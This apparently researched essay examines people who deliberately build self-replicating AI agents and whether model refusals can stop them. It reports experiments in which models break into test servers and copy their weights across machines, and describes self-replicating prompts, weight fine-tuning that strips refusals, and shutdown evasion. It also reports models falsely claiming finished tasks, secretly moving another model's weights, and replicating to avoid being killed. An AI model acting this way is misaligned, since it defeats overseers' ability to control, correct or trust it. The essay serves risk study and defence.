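# People who deliberately build self-replicating AI agents, and whether model refusals can stop them

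## What a self-replicating AI agent is, and whom a refusal binds

A self-replicating AI agent is a program, built around a language model, that sets up working copies of itself, each of which can do the same. Researchers have made such agents in laboratories, and hobbyists have announced them. Some AI companies train their models to refuse requests for them.

In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) told a range of models to break into a test server and install a working AI agent there. OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which runs on the company's own computers, refused in 46 of 82 attempts. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a Chinese model that anyone can download, refused in none of 31. A user whom GPT-5.4 refused could have used Qwen instead.

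A refusal determines only how one model responds to one request. The person who made the request can still rephrase it, try another model, or download a model and modify it. How much protection do refusals give against people who want a self-replicating agent and can keep trying models until one helps?

### Models, weights and harnesses

A language model is a very large file of numbers, called weights, that a computer uses to work out what text should come next. Developers first set the weights by training on enormous amounts of writing, then adjust them with further training on how the model should behave. This further training gives the model its dispositions, including a tendency to decline certain requests. Anyone who has the file can run the model. Some companies, called providers, keep the file private and sell access to the model, while others publish the file, which makes the model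 open-weight.

A model by itself only turns text into more text. To do anything else it needs a harness, the software that runs the commands the model writes and returns the results so that the model can choose the next step. The model and harness together make up an agent. *Agents of Chaos*, a study of a popular free harness named OpenClaw, describes it as connecting a model to lasting memory, tools, a schedule and messaging channels.

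A language model alone cannot copy itself because, as *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026) points out, it normally has no way to read its own weights. An agent working on the computer that stores the weights file can copy it like any other file, but an agent that uses a provider's model cannot, because the file never leaves the provider. In the experiment with GPT-5.4, the model could not copy its own weights, so the researchers had it install a Qwen model instead. Strictly speaking, that is not self-replication, though the difference may not matter to someone who wants an agent that spreads.

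Definitions of a self-replicating agent differ on whether it must copy its own weights. Under the strict definition in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), the agent must reproduce its weights, application code and software environment on other machines without human supervision. A looser definition, better suited to asking what builders can do, counts any agent whose copies work and can copy themselves again, whether or not the weights are copied.

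The words "copy themselves again" matter, because replication stops at a copy that cannot reproduce. Each round of copying is a generation. The reproduction number, R, a term from the study of epidemics, is the average number of working copies that each copy makes before somebody shuts it down. Starting from one agent, generation *n* has on average R^*n* members. The tenth generation therefore averages 1,024 members if R is 2, but only about 0.1 if R is 0.8, which means the line has probably died out.

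Refusals can lower R at every generation, because each copy runs a model that may refuse. If every copy refused with probability *p*, R would fall to (1 − *p*)R. A model that refused half the time would therefore cut R from 1.6 to 0.8, and a population that had been growing would shrink. This is only a rough guide, because refusals depend heavily on circumstances. A builder, meaning anyone who sets up a replicator on purpose, can also look for a model whose *p* is close to zero.

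### Three things that can be copied

Copying the weights together with the harness moves the most data. For the largest open-weight model that Air and colleagues tested, this meant moving about 119 gigabytes to a machine with enough graphics processors to run it. Once installed, the copy needs only that machine, its electricity and usually a network connection, and the model's developer cannot recall it. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, a study from the AI company Anthropic, Zhou and Freeman (2026) note that such a replicator has no central point to shut off, so the owner or host of each machine has to shut down the copy on it. A replicator that spreads by breaking into other computers is called an AI worm, after the older computer worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to the next without human help. Zhou and Freeman add that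 an AI worm might download its weights from a public site at each new machine instead of carrying them, in which case the site's owner would also have some control over its spread.

An agent that rents its model from a provider has far less to copy. The essay *Personality Self-Replicators* puts the text files that distinguish one OpenClaw agent from another at around 50 kilobytes, less than a two-millionth of those 119 gigabytes. The harness is free to download, and the model stays on the provider's computers, where it answers the copy's requests as it did the original's. In the essay's harmless example, Alice tells her agent, BobClaw, to copy itself to a rented server. While she sleeps, BobClaw sets up the server on her account, installs the harness, copies its files over and starts the new agent.

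Alice now pays for two agents, and their dependence on outside services makes them vulnerable. Each copy needs a host for its files, a model provider that will answer its requests, and money for both, although some hosts give small servers away. The host can close the server, the provider can block the requests, and a payment company can stop the card. The essay's author doubts that this would always be simple, because somebody would first have to notice the agent, which from outside looks like any other web application that calls a model. An agent blocked by one provider may move to another, and the author does not know how hard it would be to shut down a cryptocurrency token. An agent that works well enough with an open-weight model does not need a model provider, though somebody still has to supply the hardware.

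In the simplest case, the builder needs no agent of their own, only a prompt that spreads through other people's AI applications. A prompt is the text that a user or a program gives to a model, and some prompts cause an application to repeat them in its output. If another AI application reads that output automatically, the prompt spreads to it. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reviews the best-known demonstration, Morris II, which its inventors tested on email assistants loaded with 2,000 messages from 20 employees of the energy company Enron. In one configuration, about one generated message in five compromised another assistant. The attack required no clicks, but the assistants had to store, retrieve and process incoming mail unattended, and the test took place in a controlled setting. *AgentWorm* (2026) reports a message that passed through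 up to five steps between agents on a private network, without access to servers, credentials or weights, and that weakened mainly because the models garbled it when they repeated it.

A bare prompt runs on other people's applications and models, at their expense. The operator of each application can stop it by limiting what the application may do on its own. In the *AgentWorm* tests, an isolation setting already built into the harness stopped the spread completely, but almost none of the public configurations the researchers surveyed used effective controls.

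A builder who copies weights or rents a model chooses the model, and therefore how often it refuses. If the builder releases only a self-replicating prompt, the model that must refuse is the victim's, and the builder can't replace or retrain it. Training models to refuse should therefore matter more in this case, and OpenAI appears to agree. *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* (Cross, 2026) reports that the company found such prompts in simulations, observed no effect outside them, and plans to train future models not to reproduce them.

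### Refusal, filter, ban and law

People use the word "safety" for several kinds of protection, and they do not all survive a change of model.

A refusal comes from the model itself and is not always open. In 2025 the British AI Security Institute's *RepliBench*, a set of tests of the skills that replication requires, found that some models noticed they were in a simulated environment and declined to continue. Others skipped steps that looked ethically dubious, or reported finishing a task on which they had taken no action. Such behaviour makes a model's abilities harder to measure, because a quiet refusal looks much like a failure.

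A filter is separate software on the provider's computers. It inspects requests and answers, and it can block something the model would have allowed. OpenAI, for example, lists the training of its models separately from its "layered safeguards, and real-time monitoring". An account ban is even less selective, because the provider stops serving the customer and even harmless requests from that account fail.

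The law applies to the person, whichever model they use. Breaking into someone else's computer is a crime in most countries, with or without AI, so the builder of a worm commits an offence as soon as it spreads to a stranger's machine. But an agent like Alice's, which copies itself onto a server its owner has paid for, doesn't break into anything, and it is hard to see how a law against unauthorised access would apply to it.

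If the builder downloads the weights and runs them on a machine at home, the filter and the ban no longer apply, because both exist only on the provider's side. The refusal remains, because training wrote it into the weights, but the builder can now change those weights. Air and colleagues state that fine-tuning, a further and usually brief round of training, can remove the safety training of open-weight models. The law is the only one of the four protections that the builder cannot switch off, and it is slow. *Personality Self-Replicators* gives the example of Emotet, a piece of conventional malware. Agencies from eight countries jointly seized servers and made arrests in 2021, but Emotet was spreading again within a year.

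### Whose idea the copying was

Much research on replication concerns agents that nobody told to copy anything. Fortune (2026) reported on an experiment, led by the Berkeley computer scientist Dawn Song, in which a model moved another model's weights to a different server when it appeared that no human was watching. Its prompt contained nothing about protecting the other model. SecurityWeek's *Conflicting Test Goals Pushed Claude Agents to Deploy Self-Replicating Malware* describes an Anthropic test in which three instances of the same Claude model received incompatible programming assignments on a shared project and used self-replicating malware against one another.

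Researchers disagree about how much of this comes from the model and how much from the set-up. The same Fortune article cites work by Google DeepMind suggesting that much of the scheming to avoid shutdown in earlier reports was due to prompts that stressed how important the goal was. Air and colleagues note that by the end of 2025 the AI Security Institute had seen no spontaneous attempt at self-replication in its evaluations.

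Some cases fall in between. Wired's *AI Worms and Viruses Are Coming* (2026) describes a study by Xudong Pan of Fudan University and colleagues in which 11 of 32 models replicated after being told, roughly, not to let themselves be killed. Copying would serve that goal, though the instructions did not call for it.

When an agent replicates on a person's orders, a refusal can accomplish less than training can when an agent acts on its own initiative. Air and colleagues divide self-replication into propensity, whether a system tries, and capability, whether it succeeds when it does. If an agent acts on its own initiative, training that removes the propensity removes the danger. A builder supplies the propensity, so the model has to contribute only the capability, and the builder can help with that too. *RepliBench* lists four things an agent must do to replicate unaided: obtain its weights,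 set itself up on new machines, find money or computing power, and stay out of human control. A builder can download the weights, rent the first machine and pay the bill. In the 2025 tests, every model failed a simulated bank-style identity check, and the institute concluded that agents would face significant barriers in the financial system "without human enablers". A builder is such an enabler and could probably pass the check with their own passport.

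Three kinds of people deliberately build self-replicating AI agents. Hobbyists work in the open, out of curiosity or conviction. One is Sigil, the creator of Automaton, a project that promises agents with no human operator. Criminals and states have motives ranging from extortion to espionage, and the experts interviewed for Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* worried more about criminals with AI agents than about AI acting alone. Researchers build replicators to learn whether they work. A team from the University of Toronto, Cambridge and elsewhere built a prototype that runs its model on the processors of the machines it has taken over, as described by Clark (2026) in *Import AI 467*.

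## The argument that one willing person is enough

None of these builders needs anyone else's permission, which suggests a simple argument against relying on refusals. If thousands of people could build a self-replicating agent and only one has to do it, the number of others a model refused to help makes little difference.

The argument has four premises. Many people can build a replicator, or soon will be able to. Each of them decides alone, so a cautious majority cannot stop a reckless few. Some of them want to build one. And one success is enough, because a working replicator keeps copying itself without its builder.

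Nobody has counted the people who could build a self-replicating agent today, but the number is probably growing. Air and colleagues expect that even people with few resources may soon be able to deploy such agents. They cite AI Security Institute tests that measured a rise in replication ability from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025. The argument's weakest premise is that one success is enough, because most things that can copy themselves still die out.

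### Counting the people who might try

Suppose that *N* people are able to build a replicator, and that each has a probability *w* of trying in a given year, whatever the others do. The chance that one particular person holds off is 1 − *w*. The chance that all of them hold off is (1 − *w*)^*N*, so the chance of at least one attempt is

1 − (1 − *w*)^*N*.

Suppose *w* is 1 in 1,000, a figure chosen only for illustration, since no survey supports it. With 10,000 able people, the chance of at least one attempt in a year is about 99.995%. With 1,000 it is 63%, and with 100 it is 9.5%.

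Refusals can change this result only by reducing *N* or *w*, and the effect depends on the initial *N*. If refusals put replication out of reach for nine in ten of the people who could otherwise do it, and 10,000 were able before, the yearly chance of an attempt falls from near certainty to 63%. If 1,000 were able before, it falls from 63% to 9.5%. Reducing it to 1% would mean leaving only about ten people in the world who could do it. The risk also accumulates over time. If 100 people remain able and their yearly odds stay the same, the chance of at least one attempt over ten years is 63%.

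Refusals can still be useful when *N* is large. Cutting the number of able people from 10,000 to 1,000 also cuts the expected number of attempts from ten a year to one. That is a large improvement if most attempts fail, or if investigators can deal with one a year but not ten, even though the chance of at least one attempt falls much less.

An experienced programmer can write whatever a model refuses to write, and so stays in *N*. Someone who depends on a model for every step drops out of *N* only if every model good enough for the job refuses. If 20 models were good enough and each independently refused a given person with probability 90%, the chance that all 20 refused would be only 12%. Companies copy one another's training methods, so their models' refusals are probably not independent, and all 20 might refuse more often than that. But if even one developer has a different policy, anyone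 who has heard of its model can use that model instead.

### Builders who mean well

Some people who build replicators believe they are doing good. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) explains why good intentions offer little protection when many people can act alone. It describes a hypothetical group whose members all want what is best for everybody, and in which any member can take a step that affects everybody. Each member estimates the step's value with some random error. If the step is harmful, most members will see that it is. But the most optimistic member is the one who acts, and the larger the group, the more optimistic that member is likely to be.

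Let *V* be the true value of the step, which is negative if the step does harm, and let *F* be the cumulative distribution of the errors, so that *F*(*x*) is the chance of an error no larger than *x*. A member wrongly judges a harmful step worthwhile when the error is larger than −*V*, which happens with probability 1 − *F*(−*V*). This probability replaces *w*, so the chance that somebody acts is 1 − *F*(−*V*)^*N*. For example, if the errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and the true value is −1, each member has about a 16% chance of misjudging the step. With four members, the chance that at least one acts is about 50%.

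The name "unilateralist's curse" echoes the "winner's curse" in auctions, where the highest bidder tends to be the one who most overestimated the item's value. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, points out that the winner may have paid too much by every other bidder's estimate.

One of Bostrom and colleagues' historical examples involves replication. In the mid-nineteenth century Australia had almost no wild rabbits, though many people could have brought some in. In 1859 Thomas Austin, a wealthy grazier, imported a dozen or two, reportedly saying they could do little harm. Their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

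Publication is another example. Until the late 1970s only four governments are thought to have known how a hydrogen bomb works, and each kept it secret. Then the staff of *The Progressive*, an American magazine, worked out the mechanism and printed it, because they thought nuclear secrecy did more harm than spreading the knowledge would. A researcher who gets a replicator to work must similarly decide whether to publish the details. Publishing could help defenders, but it would also add to *N* everyone who can follow the instructions but couldn't have worked them out. One researcher who favours openness can make the details public even if all the others keep them secret.

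Bostrom and colleagues recommend that people in this position become less willing to act alone. They can pool what they know, put the question to a vote, follow an existing law or custom, or require a higher estimated value before acting. In one version of the model, where a typical action does as much good as harm, a person should act only if the estimated value is above 0.54 when two people are able to act, and above 1 when four are. Molecular biologists did something similar in 1974, when they suspended work on recombinant DNA until they could discuss its dangers together at the Asilomar conference the following February.

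Such remedies work only on people who care what the others think. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, objects that people often treat the curse as a flaw in collective action that affects all agents. People who know that they may be wrong, and that others have held back, can allow for it. But advice to consult others or defer to them will not help with criminals who want a replicator for extortion, because they have not misjudged the common good. The formula with *N* and *w* still applies to them, but *w* now measures greed or malice.

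*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* disputes the paper's whole outlook and defends acting without society's consent. Bostrom and colleagues had already conceded part of this, noting that Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers although most of his colleagues with access would presumably have voted against it, and that mavericks began much of what people now call progress. But they suspect that people remember the successes better than the failures. They also observe that the problem is worse when an action cannot be undone. That is the better reason to apply their advice to replicators, since a harmful one may be very hard to recall.

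### From one launch to a lasting population

The calculation so far does not account for attempts that fail. A replicator's first copies may crash, run out of money or be shut down by an attentive administrator, and replication may stop before anyone hears of it.

Mathematicians have studied this kind of problem since the Victorians worried about aristocratic surnames dying out. Assume that each copy makes a random number of further working copies, *R* on average, and that the number follows a Poisson distribution, the usual pattern for events that happen independently and at a steady rate. Let *q* be the probability that a line started by one agent eventually dies out. If the first agent makes *k* copies, the line dies out only if the lines of all *k* copies do, and the probability of that is *q*^*k*. Averaging over all possible values of *k* gives

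*q* = exp(*R*(*q* − 1)).

The equation always has the solution *q* = 1. If *R* is 1 or less, it has no smaller solution, so the line is certain to die out. If *R* is above 1, it has a smaller solution, which is the probability that the line dies out.

When *R* is 1.2, each agent more than replaces itself on average, but the line still dies out 69% of the time. In 30% of cases, the first agent makes no working copies. When *R* is 2, the line dies out about 20% of the time. Most lines that die out do so early, while they have few agents, because a run of bad luck is much less likely to wipe out a thousand agents than to wipe out three.

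One willing person may be enough partly because that person can keep trying. Ten independent launches at an *R* of 1.2 all fail only about 2% of the time. The formula gives the same result whether ten builders each start one agent or one builder starts ten, so a single person with enough money for ten servers can get much the same odds.

The table below combines the two calculations. It again assumes that each able person has a 1 in 1,000 chance of trying in a year, and it generously assumes that every attempt puts one working replicator online.

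| People able to build one | Chance of an attempt in a year | Chance of a lasting population, *R* = 1.2 | Chance of a lasting population, *R* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 96% | over 99.9% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 27% | 55% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 3% | 8% |

If *R* were 1 or less, both of the last two columns would be zero in every row, however many people tried. Unlike discouraging builders, keeping *R* down therefore works even when *N* is enormous. Refusals by the copies themselves also lower *R*. If each copy refused 40% of the time, an *R* of 2 would drop to 1.2, and the chance that the line dies out would rise from 20% to 69%. However, a builder can avoid this by choosing a more willing model.

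Even a line of agents that is bound to die out can do harm before it does. When *R* is below 1, a single agent gives rise to 1/(1 − *R*) agents on average, counting itself. That is ten agents if *R* is 0.9 and a hundred if it is 0.99. If a builder starts 1,000 agents with an *R* of 0.9, the expected total is about 10,000 before the last one stops.

### What the formula leaves out

The launches in the calculation are independent, but real ones probably would not be. Builders are likely to choose from the same few models and harnesses, and worms may all exploit the same software flaw. If the ten lines could only fail together, because one patch would stop them all, the chance of all ten failing would be 69% instead of 2%. The builders' chances of success are also linked. If there is a one in three chance that no model available this year is capable enough, the chance that anyone succeeds this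 year cannot exceed two thirds, even with a million people trying.

*R* would not stay constant either. Administrators would learn to recognise the agent, hosts would close accounts, and a worm would use up the easiest targets. The faster the agent spread, the less time administrators and hosts would have to respond. Zhou and Freeman, who studied replication on cheap household devices such as smart ovens and Android TV boxes, think that a population of these replicators might take days to double. If it doubled every three days, one agent would need a month to become about a thousand, which would leave time to react if somebody noticed.

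Assuming a Poisson distribution may also overstate the builder's chances. At the same *R*, a line is more likely to die out if a few copies make most of the new ones and many make none. Under a geometric distribution, which is more uneven, the chance of dying out is 1/*R*. That is 83% at an *R* of 1.2, where the Poisson formula gives 69%, and 50% at an *R* of 2, where the Poisson formula gives 20%.

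Adaptation helps the builder. A biological virus adapts through random mutations, but an AI agent can rewrite its own instructions after a failure and pass the new version to its copies. *Anthropic报告* (凤凰网 [Phoenix], 2026), a Chinese news article about Zhou and Freeman's study, reports Anthropic as saying that agents are getting better at passing on such improvements. A line that begins with an *R* of 0.9 is certain to die out if *R* stays at 0.9, but one useful change in one copy could raise *R* above 1 for that copy's descendants.

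The record so far gives a rough check on the numbers. If 10,000 people had been able to build a replicator last year, with the same odds of trying and an *R* of 1.2, there would have been a 96% chance of a lasting population appearing. According to Phoenix, Anthropic had found no replicator fully out of control by October 2026. Sourbut (2026), in *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*, also writes that full escape remains hypothetical, although AI systems have already broken into computers and broken out of the environments meant to contain them. At least one of the illustrative figures is therefore probably too high for 2026, unless a slow replicator is already running unnoticed. The number of able people and *R* are the most likely to be too high, and both depend on how good the models are, so neither should be expected to stay low.

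### METR on rogue replication

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, was among the first to study this danger. In July 2023, when it was known as ARC Evals, it proposed a threat model called "autonomous replication and adaptation", which covers a model's ability to gather resources, copy itself and deal with unfamiliar problems in the outside world. *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025) reports that METR did not require the model to steal its own weights or otherwise escape its developer's control. The threat model could therefore include agents that a person had started on purpose.

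The early results were modest. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of dangers from AI, reports that in METR's 2023 tests, GPT-4 and Claude could navigate websites to obtain computing power and set up a basic server to run a model. They also persuaded people to solve CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to block bots, by claiming to have poor eyesight. The survey puts the threshold for autonomous replication at tasks that would take a person weeks. In 2025, GPT-5 could complete software tasks that take a person about two and a quarter hours half of the time.

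METR published a fuller account, *The Rogue Replication Threat Model*, in November 2024, and used it to judge new models. In its late-2025 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR defined rogue replication as the ability to acquire and keep the resources needed to operate independently of humans, and to evade shutdown. It named this and the automation of AI research as two developments that could lead towards an AI takeover.

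METR based its evaluation on the time horizon, the length of software task (measured by how long human experts take) that a model completes successfully half the time. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max this was 2 hours and 42 minutes, with wide uncertainty. METR then estimated a worst case for OpenAI's models over the next six months by extending the trend of recent years, using the pessimistic end of the range, and allowing for the possibility that OpenAI had comparable models in-house well before releasing them. This gave a time horizon of 13 hours and 25 minutes by April 2026.

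METR judged that this would not be enough. An agent trying to survive on its own would have to cope with fraud investigators and the police, which demands far more reliability than a programming test does. Agents also tended to do worse in practice than in tests. Some that could solve hour-long programming problems made catastrophic mistakes when stocking a vending machine or organising a simple party. METR therefore considered rogue replication within six months "very unlikely".

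That verdict is reassuring about agents that have to manage alone, but it is much weaker evidence about agents with a builder's help. METR stated that it had not assessed misuse, and Air and colleagues note that an agent acting on its own initiative faces barriers that an agent with a builder's help does not. The forecast also covered only the period to April 2026, and METR warned that a break in the trend would invalidate it.

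By October 2026 some models had come closer to the threshold. Zhou and Freeman report that the Chinese model GLM-5.2 and stronger models could replicate from start to finish in a simplified test. Models with 30 billion parameters or fewer could perform many of the separate steps but made mistakes when combining them. (Parameters are the numbers in a model's weights, and their count measures its size.) If small models keep improving at the usual rate, Zhou and Freeman expect them to reach GLM-5.2's level by the end of 2026. This result does not contradict METR's judgement, because a simplified test is much easier than staying hidden from the police, but it does suggest that copying is no longer the difficult part.

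Meanwhile, some of the attention had moved to risks that involve no outside builder. Air and colleagues mention that past versions of OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety frameworks listed autonomous replication as an ability to track. METR's large study, *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), examined the risk from agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use inside their own companies.

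Work on how to shut down a replicating population is also discouraging. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) considers agents that operate across many organisations and concludes that once such a population is loose, no single party has the authority to enforce a shutdown everywhere. The organisation that first deployed the agents may still be held responsible for what they do, though it no longer oversees them. Anthropic's advice, quoted in ABC News' *Anthropic warns AI models could soon copy themselves in small devices* (2026), is to make systems harder to infect and to "prepare to deal with a world where they are here to stay".

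### Able, reckless and effective

Perhaps very few people are both able to build a replicator and reckless enough to release one. A skilled programmer usually has a career to lose, while someone who would release an uncontrolled agent for fun may lack the patience to make it work. Criminals who want money may hold back because an agent they can't control could attract the police without earning them anything. If the chance that an able person tries in a given year is 1 in 100,000 instead of 1 in 1,000, then 10,000 able people would produce at least one attempt in only 9.5% of years.

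Bostrom and colleagues note that some people lack the means to take a step because they thought it was a bad idea and stopped preparing for it. The people who have the means are therefore not a representative sample of everyone with the talent to acquire them. People who have spent months getting an agent to copy itself are probably more likely to be enthusiastic about releasing one than programmers in general.

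Better models also reduce how much skill a reckless person needs to succeed, since the model can do most of the work. Refusals could do the most good here. If skilled people are mostly unwilling and willing people are mostly unskilled, refusals keep willing people from getting the skill they lack. Refusals would not stop the rare person who is both willing and skilled, and they stop no one once a single capable model provides the help. Until then, they could prevent a large share of the attempts that cheap, capable models would otherwise make possible.

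A sceptic might accept all of this and still doubt that a launch would be a disaster. Computer worms have copied themselves for decades without taking over anything. Sourbut writes that cyberattacks do trillions of dollars of damage a year but remain largely manageable, because defenders find and fix many weaknesses at least as soon as attackers find them. An ordinary worm also can't spread to a machine that lacks the flaw it was written to exploit.

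An AI worm might be able to adapt to many kinds of hardware. In Zhou and Freeman's tests, a model with nine billion parameters got an AI model running on eight of nine types of hardware, and they expect such a replicator to work out how to use unfamiliar devices. *The AI Risk Spectrum* goes much further, arguing that a replicator could hide, resist shutdown and keep improving until people permanently lost control of AI.

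The evidence that self-replicating agents could spread is much better than the evidence that they could take over. A small model on a smart oven has little computing power to improve itself with, and METR treats replication as something that might precede a takeover, with much still to happen in between. But the argument that one willing person is enough is worrying even without a takeover, because spreading can do great harm by itself, as Austin's rabbits did to Australia's farmers.

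## Experiments in which a person asks a model to replicate

How far refusals lower *R* depends on how often a model refuses and on how often it succeeds when it doesn't. Since 2025 several research teams have measured one or both by acting as a builder would: they gave an agent some computers and told it to copy itself. (Some models also try it unasked. Zhang and colleagues found in September 2025 that over half of the models they tested did so under operational pressure.)

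### Tests that supplied the access

Xudong Pan and colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai describe an early, large test in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*. They connected 32 open-weight models to the same simple harness and gave each ten attempts. The agent had to start a separate, working copy of itself in a new container, a walled-off part of a computer that behaves like its own machine. The researchers gave the agent the container's credentials, so it did not have to break in or pay for anything, but it had to transfer its weights and harness, work out what software was missing, and start everything up. An attempt succeeded if the copy replied to a greeting before the time limit, which was two hours for the larger models and 40 minutes for the others.

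Eleven of the 32 models replicated at least once. Qwen2.5-32B and one version of Mistral Large did best, with seven successes in ten attempts. Qwen2.5-14B, which can run on an ordinary personal computer, succeeded three times. The models in these trials were simply told to replicate. Wired linked the figure of 11 out of 32 to an order to avoid being killed, but that order was used in a separate test of a single model.

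Pan and colleagues published no count of refusals, but they must have met few, because they complain that the models were "always agreeing" to replicate and ask developers to train models to refuse more often. They also didn't ask any copy to replicate in turn, though a copy that answered the greeting had the same software as its parent and could presumably have done so.

The British AI Security Institute instead tested the skills needed for replication separately. Its *RepliBench*, published in April 2025, has 20 families of tasks covering four skills, from obtaining the weights to staying out of human control. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 families, and on the hardest versions of nine. The scoring was generous because it measured the chance of at least one success in ten attempts. If the attempts are independent, a model needs only about a 7% chance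 on each to reach 50%. A builder who can start an agent ten times can rely on those odds, but an agent acting alone may get only one try before somebody notices it. The institute acknowledged in its summary that replication might soon become possible "with human assistance".

The institute saw models refuse, sometimes openly and sometimes without saying so, but did not report how often. The 2025 scores therefore do not distinguish tasks the models were unable to do from tasks they refused.

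The rise from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025 that Air and colleagues cite comes from the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025), which follows 11 of the 20 families over time. The leading models did best at obtaining money and computing power and worst at installing themselves on new machines and keeping access to them. A builder can easily supply money and computing power, but in every generation after the first, the agents have to handle installation and access themselves, and the builder may no longer be around. The institute also warns that its tasks are simplified versions of what an agent would face on the open internet. *SOCK* (2025), another benchmark for self-replication, found significant obstacles to sustaining it, including models losing track of earlier information.

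### Breaking in before copying

An AI worm must break into a machine and then install itself there, but these tests did not combine the two steps. Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI abilities, combined them in experiments that Air and colleagues published in May 2026.

Each run began with two containers on a private network, one holding the agent and the other a small web application with a deliberate security flaw. The researchers gave the agent its instructions and left it alone. The agent had to find the flaw, use it to get a login for the underlying machine, take control of that machine, and install a working model and harness on it.

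The four open-weight models, all from the Qwen family, copied their own weights. Each ran as two agents. The first broke in and then started the second to do the copying, because a single agent would have filled its context, the limited amount of text a model can take into account at once. Six commercial models from Anthropic and OpenAI each did the whole job as a single agent, installing Qwen3.5-122B. The researchers used general-purpose harnesses and did not fine-tune any model for the task.

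Air and colleagues followed each run through eight milestones, four for the break-in and four for the copying. The table shows the share of runs that reached each milestone, excluding runs in which the model refused.

| Milestone | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.6-27B | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finds the web application | 96% | 100% | 97% | 100% |
| Obtains a login | 72% | 58% | 97% | 100% |
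| Logs in to the target machine | 66% | 58% | 97% | 94% |
| Has full control of it | 64% | 58% | 97% | 94% |
| Finds the model files to copy | 26% | 56% | 97% | 94% |
| Copies the weights across | 19% | 56% | 97% | 81% |
| Starts the model on the target | 19% | 33% | 94% | 33% |
| The new copy answers requests | 19% | 33% | 81% | 33% |

The commercial models almost always broke into the target. They differed in how often they completed the slow technical work that followed, and the newer ones did much better at it. Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, took full control of the target in all 36 of its runs but produced a working copy in only two. Opus 4.6, released nine months later, produced one in 29 of the 36 runs it did not refuse. GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 never produced one, and GPT-5.4 did so in 12 of 36 runs. An outside expert, Casanova-Mazet, told Live Science that the trajectory is what is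 "genuinely new."

Qwen3.5-122B failed most often at the handover. It gained full control 30 times but started the second agent in only 15 of those runs. Air and colleagues attribute most failures after that point to the agent's context overflowing or the transfer timing out. A builder might fix both by improving the harness, without changing the model. The smaller Qwen3.6-27B broke in slightly less often but did better overall, on a single graphics processor that rents for one or two dollars an hour.

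The samples are small, so the ranking of the two Qwen models is less certain than the percentages make it look. With nine successes in 47 runs, the true success rate for Qwen3.5-122B could plausibly be anywhere from 10% to 33%.

A more serious reservation is that Air and colleagues built the targets and made them easy. Each had one simple flaw and no firewall, intrusion detection or limit on repeated requests. Each also stored a login for the whole machine inside the web application, which real applications seldom do. The agents knew the target's address from the start, and the target always had processors powerful enough to run the model. Few machines on the internet do, and the researchers think that finding one that is both reachable and vulnerable would probably be the main bottleneck. The figures in the upper half of the table are therefore weak evidence of how often an agent could break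 into a company's server. Those in the lower half are more informative, because copying a model to a machine the agent already controls is much the same task anywhere.

### A chain across four machines

Air and colleagues also tested whether the copies could copy themselves. They call each step of copying a hop, so the first hop produces generation one. They first tested one hop at a time. After Qwen3.5-122B installed a copy, they saved the container as the agent had left it, started the copy, and gave it a new target with a different flaw. The copies succeeded in 10 of 114 runs at the second hop, and in 6 of the 94 runs they did not refuse at the third.

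For a more realistic test, the researchers rented four separate machines from three companies, in Canada, the United States, Finland and India. They gave Qwen3.6-27B one prompt on the Canadian machine and did not intervene after that. The agent broke into the American machine, installed its weights and harness there, passed on the prompt and started the copy. That copy replicated to the Finnish machine in the same way, and the copy there replicated to the Indian one. The three replications took 2 hours and 41 minutes in total. The last copy was working and could have continued, but the researchers stopped it.

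It was a single demonstration, so it gives no success rate. The researchers had also arranged the route in advance, setting up every machine so that the next target always appeared under the same name. But each copy ran on the machine it had taken over and attacked from there, which counts as self-replication over three generations under even the strictest definition.

Zhou and Freeman tested a larger network in October 2026, and their result is harder to classify. According to The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026), they used eight cloud machines behind a firewall, each imitating an Android device. GLM-5.2 spread to all eight in four trials out of five, and no other open-weight model in the test completed the full cycle. Every imitation device had an open connection that required no login, so Zhou and Freeman treat the result as an upper limit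 on what would happen outside the test. The devices were too small to run GLM-5.2, which directed the copying from a server elsewhere.

Gregory Kurtzer, who founded the operating system Rocky Linux, objected that the experiment involved no self-replication, no hacking and no agency, and that the set-up was engineered to succeed. He is right about self-replication if "self" means the model that does the work, because GLM-5.2 never moved to the devices. His objection to the set-up also applies to the chain of Qwen copies, but his objection about self-replication doesn't.

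Another of Zhou and Freeman's tests shows that cheap hardware is still very slow. They split a model with 26 billion parameters across 15 Android TV boxes, and it produced 0.39 tokens (words or parts of words) a second. At that speed, a thousand tokens take 43 minutes, and an agent can easily need many thousands to install a copy.

### How often the models refused

Most of this research measures models' ability to replicate. Air and colleagues also counted refusals, and their figures are the best available on how much refusals would hinder someone building a self-replicating agent. The last two columns of the table show the average number of runs each model needed to produce one working copy.

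| Model | Runs | Refusals | Refusal rate | Working copies | Runs per copy, without refusals | Runs per copy, with refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, first hop | 124 | 77 | 62% | 9 | 5.2 | 13.8 |
| Qwen3.5-122B, second hop | 114 | 0 | 0% | 10 | 11.4 | 11.4 |
| Qwen3.5-122B, third hop | 421 | 327 | 78% | 6 | 15.7 | 70.2 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 26 | 1 | 4% | 0 | none made | none made |
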